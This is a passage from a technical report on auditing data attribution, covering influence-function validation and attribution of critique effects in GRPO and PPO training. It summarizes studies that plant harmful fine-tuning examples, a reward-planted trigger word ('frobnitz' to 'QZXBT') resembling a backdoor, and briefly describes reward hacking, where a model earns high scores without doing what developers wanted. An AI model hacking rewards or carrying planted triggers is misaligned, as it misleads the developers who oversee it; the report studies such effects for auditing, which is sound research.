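If the two answers differ only in the warning, an entry that makes all medical language more probable raises both terms and has little effect on B. Park and colleagues use a similar quantity for classifiers, the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), which compares the correct label with all the others. The log-odds are less useful for a long sentence, because its probability is so small that they are almost the same as log p, so the auditor does better to compare the sentence with a specific alternative.

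It is also possible to use the hedging rate itself. Let h(y) be 1 if an answer y contains a warning and 0 if it doesn't. The model's expected hedging rate on question q, and its gradient, are

B = Σ_y h(y) p(y | q)

∇B = E[h(y) ∇log p(y | q)]

Each answer either includes a warning or doesn't, but the expected rate of warnings is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so it has a gradient. To estimate this gradient, the auditor samples answers y to a question q, has a judge mark the ones with warnings (h(y) = 1 if marked, 0 otherwise), and averages h(y) ∇log p(y | q) over all of them. This estimate doesn't favor any particular wording, but it is noisy and takes many samples. Subtracting a constant baseline B from h(y) leaves the expected gradient unchanged and usually reduces the noise.

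Whatever target the auditor chooses should cover many questions that weren't in training. Min and colleagues found that as few as 50 validation examples were enough to detect the biased labels, but the examples had to resemble the training data. When they took the validation set from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620. They also had to build the set around the bias they were testing for. For length bias, they used a set in which the preferred answers were short and helpful. A general set of good medical answers would measure overall quality, so entries that improved the dosage figures could score as high as those that taught the model to hedge.

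Before computing any influence scores, the auditor can check whether the target represents the intended behavior by computing B at several checkpoints and comparing it with the hedging rate in sampled answers. If the log-probability of the pharmacist sentence doubles between two checkpoints where the model hedges equally often, the auditor needs a different target.

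## Checking influence estimates in large language models

An influence function estimates how much each entry in the critique log affected the model's behavior, but the calculation gives no sign when an estimate is wrong. Researchers check these numbers by retraining the model on altered data and seeing whether the estimates predicted the result, or by planting examples that should affect the behavior and seeing whether the method finds them.

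### Scoring an estimate

The usual comparison with retraining is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. For each subset S, train the model again without S and measure the behavior B.
3. Predict each result by adding up the influence scores of the missing examples.
4. Compare the predicted and measured results by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if they fall in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

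LDS = Spearman(−Σ_{i∈S} I(z_i), B without S − B with all the data)

Spearman correlation uses only the order of the values, so multiplying every influence score by 1,000 leaves the LDS unchanged. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in size that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them with the measured losses. An auditor who wants to say that critiques account for 5 points of a 30-point rise needs estimates of the right size, which a good LDS doesn't guarantee.

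The LDS also depends on how much data is left out. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) leaves out 1% or 5%, while *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) leaves out half. Adding up the influences of individual examples is most accurate when few are removed, so scores from the two set-ups aren't comparable.

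Planted examples are much cheaper, because they need only one trained model. But the two kinds of score can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a training set has four examples: two planted revisions that say "ask a pharmacist", a doctor's answer that describes the risks in other words, and a recipe. They add 4, 3, 9 and 0 points to the hedging rate. A method that looks for similar wording gives them scores of 6, 5, 2 and 0. (All these numbers are invented, and the effects simply add up.) Removing two examples at a time gives six subsets:

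| Removed | True drop in hedging | Drop predicted from wording |
|---|---|---|
| Both planted revisions | 7 | 11 |
| First revision, doctor's answer | 13 | 8 |
| First revision, recipe | 4 | 6 |
| Second revision, doctor's answer | 12 | 7 |
| Second revision, recipe | 3 | 5 |
| Doctor's answer, recipe | 9 | 2 |

The wording method ranks both planted revisions highest, so it recovers 100% of them, but its LDS is only 0.37. A method that reported the true effects would have an LDS of 1 but would recover only one of the two planted revisions in its top two, because the doctor's answer has a larger effect than either. Recovery is a fair test only if the planted examples are the most influential.

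### The 2024 test with harmful examples

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) planted harmful examples in the fine-tuning data of two 7-billion-parameter models. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then took harmful answers from the fine-tuned models and checked whether each method ranked a harmful training example first. The table shows how often each method did so for Llama 2.

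| Method | 20 harmful, 20 harmless | 20 harmful, 230 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient products, no curvature | 95.0% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA, an influence function | 95.0% | 0.3% |
| DataInf, an influence function | 92.5% | 7.3% |
| Similarity of activations | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Picking at random | 50% | 8% |

Li and colleagues concluded that influence functions work poorly on language models. In their experiment, the harmful fine-tuning examples as a group certainly caused the model's harmful behavior. Harmful prompts succeeded 90.48% of the time after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, compared with 0.48% after fine-tuning on the harmless examples alone.

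But removing one harmful example leaves 19 others that teach the same thing, as with near-duplicate critique entries. Each could therefore have only a small effect of its own, and a method that correctly gave it a low score would fail this test. Comparing activations avoids this problem because it only has to find texts that resemble the answer. It also did less well further down the list. For Mistral, with 230 harmless examples, its 20 highest-ranked examples included only about three of the 20 harmful ones.

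Li and colleagues also object that influence functions measure changes in a model's weights, which may not reflect changes in its behavior. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved Llama 2's weights equally far, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. The influence formula also depends on the direction of a movement, so two movements of the same length can get very different scores, and the equal distances alone aren't a problem for it.

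### Approximate curvature and unfinished training

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how much approximating the curvature matrix hurts influence estimates. They used small networks that classify 8-by-8-pixel images of digits, for which they could also compute the full matrix. For each setting, they retrained the network about 5,000 times, using 100 subsets of the training data and 50 random seeds.

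Closer approximations of the curvature predicted the results of retraining better. The full matrix and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by Gauss-Newton with one block per layer, EK-FAC, and finally K-FAC, which skips EK-FAC's step of measuring the curvature along each direction. In networks trained for different lengths of time, skipping that step accounted for 41% to 60% of the total error in the approximated curvature. Every method did worse in deeper networks, so they may also be less accurate in language models with dozens of layers.

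Damping can also make the curvature irrelevant. In a direction with curvature h, the damped inverse is 1/(h + λ). If λ is much larger than every h, this is close to 1/λ in all directions, and the influence function reduces to a plain gradient product. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens in language models, and their results with and without curvature were often close. However, they illustrated the effect with random matrices, and it depends on how large λ is relative to the curvatures. With λ = 0.1, a flat direction gets a factor of 10 and a direction with curvature 10 gets about 0.1, so the curvature still matters a great deal. An auditor can determine whether curvature matters for a particular model by computing the ranking with and without it.

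Stopping training early causes a different error. The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out the part of the curvature proportional to the model's prediction errors, which are large early in training. In networks that Hong and colleagues trained for 10 passes over the data, this omission made up 3.5% of the curvature error but caused 72% of the drop in LDS between the full matrix and K-FAC. After 1,000 passes, it caused 5% of the drop. Constitutional AI's fine-tuning took one pass, but it started from a pretrained model, which makes smaller errors than a new network.

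### The optimizer, the order of training and changes of sign

Methods such as TracIn, which follow the training run step by step, need to model each step correctly. Most assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which scales each weight's step using running averages of recent gradients. Removing an example changes those averages, and therefore the size of later steps too.

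In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked out a version that accounts for this. To test it, they removed an example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run with the same batches, and measured the change in loss. The table gives the Spearman correlation between estimated and measured effects.

| Model and learning rate | Assuming gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
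|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, but the Llama estimates were still poor at the higher learning rate. The remaining error comes mostly from treating each step's response as linear. This approximation is less accurate for larger steps, and its errors accumulate over later steps. In the digit classifiers, estimates were therefore much better for examples near the end of training than for those near the start. If the ibuprofen entry came early and a similar entry came late, an auditor shouldn't give much weight to which one ranks higher.

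The effect of an example can also reverse during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. While it was learning the first distinction, the example of a dog helped it with sparrows, since both are animals. While it was learning the second, the same example made it worse at sparrows. Retraining without the dog gave the same pattern. Removing an example for only a short stretch of training changed the loss most when the example's estimated influence peaked during that stretch.

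They found similar reversals in Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints. Very early in training, opening and closing brackets helped the model predict each other, and then the relationship flipped.

TracIn adds up influence over checkpoints, so such reversals can cancel. Suppose the ibuprofen entry adds 4 points to hedging about antihistamines early in training, when the model is learning to add warnings to medical answers, and subtracts 4 later, when it is learning which drugs need them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting total of zero may be correct for the finished model, but it hides the entry's early role in teaching the model to hedge.

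### Large gradients and shared words

A score built from gradient products grows with the length of the gradient, so an unusual example can rank high for almost any question. Suppose entry A's gradient has length 10 but barely lines up with the behavior (a cosine of 0.1), while entry B's has length 1 and lines up well (0.8). Their products are 1.0 and 0.8, so A ranks first. This could be why gradient products ranked a harmful example first only 0.1% of the time in the 2024 test, compared with the 8% expected from random picks, though Li and colleagues didn't check.

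Many researchers divide each gradient by its length, which ranks B first. But if A moves the weights ten times as far as B, its effect on the behavior may be larger. Normalizing the score therefore makes it easier to find entries about the behavior but harder to estimate what removing them would do.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found in *Under the Influence* that normalizing also has side effects. They tested whether top-ranked examples have the property the model learned from them. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences their filters had matched to a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For words such as "anymore", which need a negation, filtering cut accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then took the test items that only the model trained on all the data got right,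 and counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property.

| Property | Best share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on general text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

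For Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top-ranked sentences from K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. In a separate count, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to normalization, because a single name makes up most of a very short text.

A sentence without the property can still influence the model's behavior. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it might help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a retraining test from *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) that supports this. Removing the most influential sentences that didn't match the filtered pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

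BM25, a keyword search that does not use the model, found sentences with the right property 100% of the time in the "himself" test. This was easy because the right and wrong sentences differ by exactly the word that defines the property. If an auditor planted revisions that all contain "pharmacist", the test would be just as easy, and a perfect result would not show whether the method can detect causes.

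### Randomness between runs

No influence score can predict the differences between runs that come only from their seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom split the average squared error of a prediction B̂ into two parts:

E[(B̂ − B)²] = (B̂ − E[B])² + Var(B)

A better method can reduce only the first part. Randomness also limits the LDS. If V_data is the variance that comes from which subset is missing, V_seed the variance between seeds, and R the number of runs averaged for each subset, then even a perfect prediction of the average has a correlation of about

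√(V_data / (V_data + V_seed / R))

With equal variances, the limit is 0.71 for one run per subset and 0.99 for 50, the number Hong and colleagues used. The limit is much lower for single examples, because their effects are tiny compared with the differences between seeds. A low score may therefore result from too few runs rather than a bad method.

The alternative is to fix the seed, the order of the data and everything else except the critiques, and ask how this particular run would have turned out without them. An auditor can use this approach to explain one released model, but has to average over seeds to learn whether critiques generally make models hedge.

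### Near-exact estimates and what they cost

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, holds the randomness in training fixed and calculates the influence function exactly by differentiating backward through every step of the training run. With a random 1% of the data missing, it reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA, it reached 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The comparison somewhat disadvantages TRAK and EK-FAC, which are designed to predict the average over seeds rather than a single run. Even so, MAGIC's results show that poor scores aren't inevitable in neural networks.

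MAGIC needs the training code, the order of the data and a training run that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, which some standard set-ups don't. Each measurement takes three to five times as much compute as the training run, so studying thousands of questions separately would take a great deal of compute. An auditor can instead define B as the average hedging score over all the test questions, and MAGIC can then score every entry in the log in one calculation.

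Chen and colleagues try to reduce the computation needed when the questions have to stay separate. For a 92-million-parameter model fine-tuned on children's stories, exact influence had an LDS of 0.995. Their faster method reached 0.55 with 100 calculations for 500 questions. They also found that the best method depends on the measure used. On images, with 50 calculations, one method came closer than another to the exact influences (a relative error of 0.49 against 0.84) but had a lower LDS (0.24 against 0.34). This can happen because relative error depends mostly on the questions with large influences, while the LDS counts every question equally.

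Even an exact influence function is a slope, so it describes only small changes. MAGIC's scores fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. In Chen and colleagues' image experiments, the score for exact influence dropped from 0.91 with 1% of the data missing to 0.78 with 5% missing, though it held steady for the story model. Removing every revision from a run like Constitutional AI's would be a far larger change.

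Near-duplicates are a particular problem. In the earlier example, either of two ibuprofen entries was enough to raise hedging. Slightly reducing the weight of one would change almost nothing, so MAGIC would give both a score near zero. A random 1% of the data includes both entries only about once in 10,000 draws, so the mistake would hardly affect the LDS.

### When methods disagree

An auditor who doesn't retrain the model may not be able to confirm an influence estimate by checking whether other methods agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned with LoRA on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Rankings from these different types of methods had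 little in common, and this hardly changed from one model to another.

They also tested whether one method could predict which of two documents another would rank higher, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family, and some same-family pairs did much worse. On general instruction data, probably the closest of the five to a critique log, gradients adjusted for the Adam optimizer predicted the order given by influence functions only 56% of the time.

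Some gradient methods had almost no rank correlation with influence functions but predicted their pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth take this as agreement about the relative importance of documents, but it could also mean that the methods ranked documents in opposite orders for some test answers. They fitted a separate classifier for each test answer, and its only input was the difference between two scores, so it could only keep the gradient method's order or reverse it. If two methods agreed on half the answers and ranked documents in opposite orders on the other half, the classifier would do well on both halves while the average correlation would be near zero. An auditor relying on a reversed order would confuse the entries that increased hedging with those that reduced it.

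Agreement between methods is also weak evidence when they share a flaw. Two gradient methods that both overrate entries with large gradients will pick out the same irrelevant entries.

### How large the tested models were

| Finding | Source | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Better curvature predicts retraining better | Hong and colleagues | Digit classifiers with eight layers |
| Top-ranked sentences often lack the target property | Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2 medium |
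| Accounting for AdamW improves estimates | Deng and colleagues | 1 billion parameters |
| Exact influence predicts small random removals | Ilyas and Engstrom | 2 billion, with LoRA |
| Influence functions miss planted harmful examples | Li and colleagues | 7 billion, with LoRA |
| Families of methods disagree | Schoenegger and Roth | 8 billion, with LoRA |

None of these studies tested a model near the size of current frontier models, and none measured how well influence estimates predict the results of retraining a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues ran EK-FAC on a model with 52 billion parameters, but this shows only that the calculation is feasible at that size.

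It isn't clear how the results would differ in larger models. Grosse and colleagues saw more abstract connections as models grew, but in Sindlinger and colleagues' "himself" test, the share of correct sentences was higher for models trained on less text. The next section, "Checking attribution in reinforcement learning", covers the problems that reinforcement learning adds.

### Checks for a ranking of critique-log entries

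The first three checks require no training:

1. Compare the ranking with the length of each entry, the length of its gradient, and a BM25 search for the words in the test answers. If any of these gives nearly the same ranking, the influence scores have added little.
2. Recompute the ranking with different damping, at several checkpoints, and with the hedged test answers reworded. An entry that ranks high only for one wording of "ask a pharmacist" probably owes its place to the words. Report early and late checkpoints separately, in case their effects cancel.
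3. Run a method from another family and look at the entries near the top of both lists, including whether the two methods agree on the direction of the effect. Entries on only one list need a closer look before anyone calls them influential.

The next two require fine-tuning runs, perhaps on a smaller model. A method that fails on the smaller model is hard to trust on the large one, though success doesn't guarantee that it will work there.

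4. Plant warnings that avoid the usual vocabulary, such as "don't take this if you've had a bleeding ulcer", along with decoys that use the vocabulary without a warning, such as a pharmacy's opening hours. Train once with the warnings and once without them to confirm that they increase hedging. The method should then rank the warnings above the decoys.
5. Compute an LDS for the critiques themselves. In the usual version, whole examples disappear, which tests I(z_c), the influence of the revision. To test the critique's effect, C, choose random subsets of log entries and replace their revisions with ones the reviser wrote without the critique. Retrain, and compare the change in hedging with the sum of the C values for those entries.

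None of the studies above ran the fifth check, so a good score from any of them doesn't establish that a method can rank critiques. The check needs a fair number of runs, because even with a worthless ranking, the correlation would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√(M − 1), where M is the number of subsets. That is 0.23 for 20 subsets and 0.10 for 100, so a correlation of 0.3 from 20 subsets could easily be due to chance. If the auditor can't do enough runs to tell the ranking from chance, it is better to drop the claims about individual entries and test the critiques as a group.

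## Checking attribution in reinforcement learning

These checks assume that the training set exists before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data during training. It writes several answers, called rollouts, to a question, and a reward model or a program scores them. An update makes the high-scoring rollouts more probable, and the updated model writes the next ones. A critique usually enters this process through a single number, the score that follows it.

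### How a critique affects later rollouts

Suppose a model hedges in 20% of its answers and writes a group of four rollouts for each question. The scores can favor hedging only in groups that contain both hedged and unhedged rollouts, which is 59% of them. If a few early critiques raise the hedging rate to 30%, 75% of groups will be mixed, so later critiques will have more chances to reinforce hedging. Part of an early critique's effect therefore comes through rollouts that the model would not otherwise have written.

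*RL-IF* (2026) distinguishes an optimization effect, which comes from the update itself, from a sampling effect, which comes from the change in later rollouts. Standard influence methods estimate only the optimization effect. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that gradient methods can't directly trace the sampling effect because sampling is random and has no gradient. They add that the errors from ignoring this effect may compound exponentially from round to round.

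An auditor also has to choose between two counterfactuals. One replays the logged rollouts with the critique's effect on the scores removed. The other lets the altered model write new rollouts from that point on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) proves that replays alone can't, in general, predict the outcome of the second, even if the auditor could replay every possible continuation of the log. The exception is when the model affects later data only through its own choices, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the log covers what the altered model would do. The exception doesn't apply if the questions or the scoring also depend on the model in some unknown way, as they might if the developers keep retraining the critic on the model's latest answers.

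### From scores to updates

GRPO turns each score r into an advantage A, which determines how strongly the update pushes that rollout's probability up or down:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

The mean and standard deviation cover the rollouts for one question, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the invented example below, a reward model scores four rollouts for the ibuprofen question. The critique "states the dose with no caveat" precedes the second rollout's score. The last two columns show the effect of replacing that critique with filler text.

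| Rollout | Score with critique | Advantage | Score with filler | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose with a warning | 8 | +1.41 | 8 | +1.00 |
| Dose without a warning | 4 | −1.41 | 8 | +1.00 |
| Vague answer, no dose | 6 | 0 | 6 | −1.00 |
| Another vague answer | 6 | 0 | 6 | −1.00 |

With the critique, the update discourages the bald answer. But it also stops discouraging the vague answers, which the critique doesn't mention. An auditor who looks only at the critiqued rollout would miss this second effect.

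If we ignore refinements such as clipping, the effect of the critique on a behavior B in this one update is approximately

(η/4) Σ_i (A_i with critique − A_i with filler) ⟨∇B, ∇log p(y_i)⟩

where y_i is the text of rollout i. This is the counterpart of the replacement formula for supervised training, except that one critique changes the weight on every rollout in the group.

If all four rollouts score 6, every numerator is zero and the scores don't change the weights, however detailed the critiques were. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic scoring, notes that such groups are common even when the scoring is correct. An auditor can find them in the log without computing a gradient, but should still check whether a critique made the scores equal. If the rollout with a warning would have scored 8 without a complaint about its length, that complaint prevented an update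 that would have favored warnings.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small differences in score count as much as large ones. Scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 produce practically the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, with −0.58 for each of the three lower scores and +1.73 for the highest. A critique that barely changes a score can therefore decide the direction of an update. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips this division, so an auditor needs to know which version the developers used.

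### A planted behavior with a known cause

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether gradient methods can find the rollouts that caused a model to learn a behavior. The experiment used an open test harness, BehaviorTrace, and a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A supervised warm-up with ten examples linked the nonsense word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT". The model then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts received an 8-point bonus if they contained QZXBT. Like a critique in the score route, the bonus changed a rollout's score but not its text.

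Nautiyal measured the behavior with 20 new prompts that contained "frobnitz" but no instruction to reply with QZXBT. Across three seeds with identical settings, the trained models produced QZXBT on 20, 8 and 14 of the prompts.

Retraining confirmed that the bonus could cause the behavior. In a closely matched earlier setup, where the bonus applied throughout training, removing the rewarded rollouts lowered the rate by 0.350, 0.150 and 0.300 on the three seeds, or 7, 3 and 6 prompts out of 20. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random changed nothing on any seed. On the first seed, the model still produced QZXBT on about 13 prompts after the removal, because the warm-up had already taught it the association. The rewarded rollouts therefore caused only part of the behavior, but there was a real cause for an attribution method to find.

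### Gradient size without a target

Each method ranked all the training rollouts. Nautiyal then took as many from the top as there were rewarded rollouts and calculated the share that had received the bonus. The control ranked rollouts by gradient size, without any information about the behavior.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the behavior's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
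| Simplified TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn at checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Chance among early steps that updated the model | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

Gradient size, the control, did better than every targeted method on two of the three seeds, even though it can't indicate what a rollout taught. Without this control, precision more than four times chance would look like a success.

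Gradient size worked because when all the rollouts in a group would otherwise have equal scores, giving one a bonus makes the whole group start contributing to the step's gradient. Steps with bonuses therefore tended to have larger gradients, whatever the bonus rewarded. The same could happen with critiques. If a critic's scores vary during one stage of training and are nearly uniform afterward, a gradient method will rank that stage's entries highly for almost any behavior.

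The last row of the table shows that the methods had found little. Among the early steps that updated the model, nearly half of all rollouts had received the bonus. Picking rollouts at random from those steps, without using the gradients, would have scored 0.43 to 0.47, better than any method in the table. When Nautiyal restricted the rankings to those steps, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance.

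The methods could hardly have done better, because the code had stored one gradient per step, shared by all 16 rollouts in it, and a ranking can't separate rollouts with identical gradients. Even the best possible ranking of steps would have reached only 0.55 to 0.58. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether gradients can identify individual rollouts. An auditor with one stored gradient per step can at best find out which steps mattered.

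An earlier version of the code kept only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient, which covered the weights for about 43 tokens and left out the trigger. Nautiyal discarded those results and compressed the whole gradient instead. An auditor who stores compressed gradients should check that they cover the weights the behavior depends on.

### Verdicts that changed between samples

To test individual rollouts, Nautiyal took a checkpoint from step 100 of each run, generated new groups of rollouts, and computed a gradient for each rollout. Nautiyal used AUC, for which chance is 0.5, to measure how often a method ranked a rollout with QZXBT above one without it from the same group.

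By step 100, 82% to 93% of the rollouts contained QZXBT, and the model assigned a low probability to those without it. Fluency, measured as the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens, could therefore serve as a proxy for the behavior. On one sample from seed 2, fluency alone had an AUC of 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for gradient direction. Fluency was at least as good as every gradient method on all three checkpoints. A model that hedges in nearly every medical answer would pose the same problem, because any score that favors typical answers would appear to detect hedging.

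Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that fluency could predict. The target for gradient direction came from two sentences that differed only in the trigger word, so that their shared effects would cancel.

| AUC after controlling for fluency | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction, main sample | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient direction, another sample | 0.446 | 0.526 | |
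| Gradient size, main sample | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

In the main samples, gradient direction did no better than chance on seed 0, better than both chance and gradient size on seed 1, and better than chance but worse than size on seed 2. The confidence interval for seed 1's main sample, 0.548 to 0.700, excluded chance, so an auditor who used only that sample would have reported that the gradients identified the right rollouts. But on a fresh sample from the same checkpoint, direction did about as well as chance. The interval had reflected only the variation within one sample.

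Before running the test, Nautiyal specified that direction must clearly beat both chance and gradient size. No seed met this standard. The favorable result, on seed 1, counted as inconclusive because its confidence interval was 0.152 wide, just over the preset limit of 0.15.

### The trigger's own tokens

One signal appeared on all three seeds when Nautiyal computed gradients for the trigger's tokens alone instead of whole rollouts. Nautiyal compared these gradients with two targets. The first used QZXBT where it occurred in the model's responses, and the second put it at the start of a reply, where the model didn't normally write it. Cosine similarity was 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 with the first target but −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111 with the second, so the wrong context could hide or reverse the signal.

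The signal disappears in whole rollouts because the trigger makes up only a few tokens of a long response. An auditor studying hedging should therefore build the target from warnings in real rollouts, where they follow the dose, and compute gradients for the words of the warning separately.

It isn't clear how well this would work for warnings, which can take many forms, unlike the fixed string QZXBT. The model uses the same weights to read and write a given token, which may explain some of the similarity between two gradients for QZXBT. The test also didn't use these gradients to identify which rollouts had caused the behavior.

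### How far the BehaviorTrace results extend

Nautiyal tested one small model, one planted word and one algorithm. The problem with gradient size comes partly from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so other algorithms may not share it. The tests of individual rollouts used only cosine similarity and only checkpoints from step 100. They also used regenerated rollouts, because the logs contained hashes (short fingerprints of the text) instead of the text. "What a training audit can conclude from a critique log" discusses this problem.

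After the rollouts were regenerated, the test could measure only whether a method recognized rollouts that contained QZXBT, because the new rollouts had never been part of training and so had not affected the model. A text search recognizes them perfectly, so a high AUC would not have shown that the method finds causes.

The experiment was also easier than an audit in some ways. Nautiyal deliberately concentrated the cause in a short stretch of training, whereas critiques about missing caveats would probably be spread over the whole run. If an attribution method can't outperform gradient size in the easier case, an auditor needs strong evidence before relying on it in the harder one.

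### Better training as evidence of attribution

Several other papers report success with gradient scores in reinforcement learning. They mostly use the scores to choose training data and then show that the model learns faster or ends up more accurate. This is good evidence that the scores are useful for choosing data, but they can be useful for that without identifying what caused a behavior.

*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes any rollout whose gradient points away from the average gradient of its batch. With GRPO, the method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics to 54.8%, compared with 48.3% for ordinary training. But the score it gives each rollout doesn't depend on a target behavior, so it would be the same whether an auditor asked about hedging or spelling.

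An accuracy gain alone can't show that the right rollouts were removed. In their comparison, dropping a random 5% of rollouts raised accuracy to 52.1%, above ordinary training and above two methods that select data by comparing gradients (50.1% and 48.8%). The result for random removal varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points over five seeds, and removing 10% at random lowered the average.

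Gradient size also affects the score here, because each rollout's gradient g is part of the batch average it is compared with. In a batch of b rollouts, this adds ‖g‖²/b to the rollout's score. Jia and colleagues call this self-protection, because a rollout with a large enough gradient stays in the training set even if it conflicts with all the others. In their mathematics experiment, the ‖g‖²/b term made up most of the score.

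In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a better control, a random 10% of the questions. They repeatedly chose the 10% whose gradients best matched those of a validation set, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned 2.66 times as fast, measured in training steps. After 1,000 steps, its accuracy on the targeted tests was 70.3%, compared with 69.4% for training on all the questions and 68.0% for the random 10%, so the selection contained useful information.

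The attribution method used by Zhu and colleagues could have been wrong about most individual questions. To save time, they computed gradients from answers the model had written before training. They compared these with gradients from a later checkpoint's own answers to 50 questions. For each question, they ranked the other questions by gradient similarity. The top 10% under one method matched the top 10% under the other only 28.8% of the time. An auditor who computes gradients from a different checkpoint's rollouts may get a similarly unreliable ranking.

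Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing identification in *GradAlign*. They replaced the rewards for half of the training problems with coin flips, then selected problems whose gradients matched those of a small trusted set. At the start of training, only 17.8% of the selected problems had random rewards, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A common rule that prefers problems the model solves about half the time did far worse, at 81.8%, because coin flips make every problem look half-solved. By step 100, the share for gradient matching had risen to 29.9%.

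This shows that gradients can help identify problems that have uninformative scores. An auditor could use them to find questions on which a critic's scores are close to random. But a critic that consistently penalizes missing caveats gives informative scores, and this test doesn't establish whether the method would trace a model's hedging to those scores.

### Attribution within one round of PPO

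*Learning from the Right Rollouts* removes rollouts whose gradients conflict with those of human-preferred solutions. It uses PPO because removing one rollout under GRPO changes the advantages of the whole group, as the ibuprofen example shows. PPO compares each rollout's score with a separate model's prediction, not with the scores of other rollouts for the same prompt.

As evidence, the paper reports higher accuracy and compares the reasoning in rollouts with positive and negative scores. Among the smallest model's correct answers to mathematics problems, 30.4% of those with negative scores skipped essential steps, compared with 18.8% of those with positive scores, so the scores are related to the quality of the reasoning. But rollouts that resemble good solutions would tend to get high scores whether or not they had much effect on the model.

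Hu and colleagues tested the effect of removal more directly. They studied PPO one round at a time. Within a round, the model trains on a fixed set of data it has already generated, so TracIn applies. They removed the records with negative scores and retrained from the checkpoint at the start of the round. In navigation, driving and control tasks, the retrained model consistently performed better than the model produced by the original update. This intervention shows that the removed records, as a group, had made that round's update less effective.

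Filtering every round matched ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while random filtering did worse than ordinary training. But removing all the records with negative scores was often worse than removing only some of them. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because individual influences don't simply add up, which is a reason to doubt a ranking of single critiques. They also write that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation", mainly because it doesn't follow a record's effects into later rollouts.

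*SimHack* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted. It estimates how reinforcing hacking on one question changes the chance of hacking on others. A similar estimate for critiques would measure how much rewarding a warning about ibuprofen raises hedging about antihistamines. Because this would only measure the effect of one question on another, an auditor would still have to find out whether a critique was the reason the warning scored well.

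An auditor can adapt the one-round test to critiques by training two models from the same saved checkpoint. One model gets a round of updates with the logged scores, and the other gets a round with the scores the reward model gives when filler replaces the critiques. The difference in hedging between the two models is the critiques' optimization effect for that round. One round may change hedging very little, so the auditor should measure it on many questions and repeat both updates with several seeds. To include the sampling effect, the auditor has to continue training each model on its own rollouts.

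## Retraining without the critiqued examples
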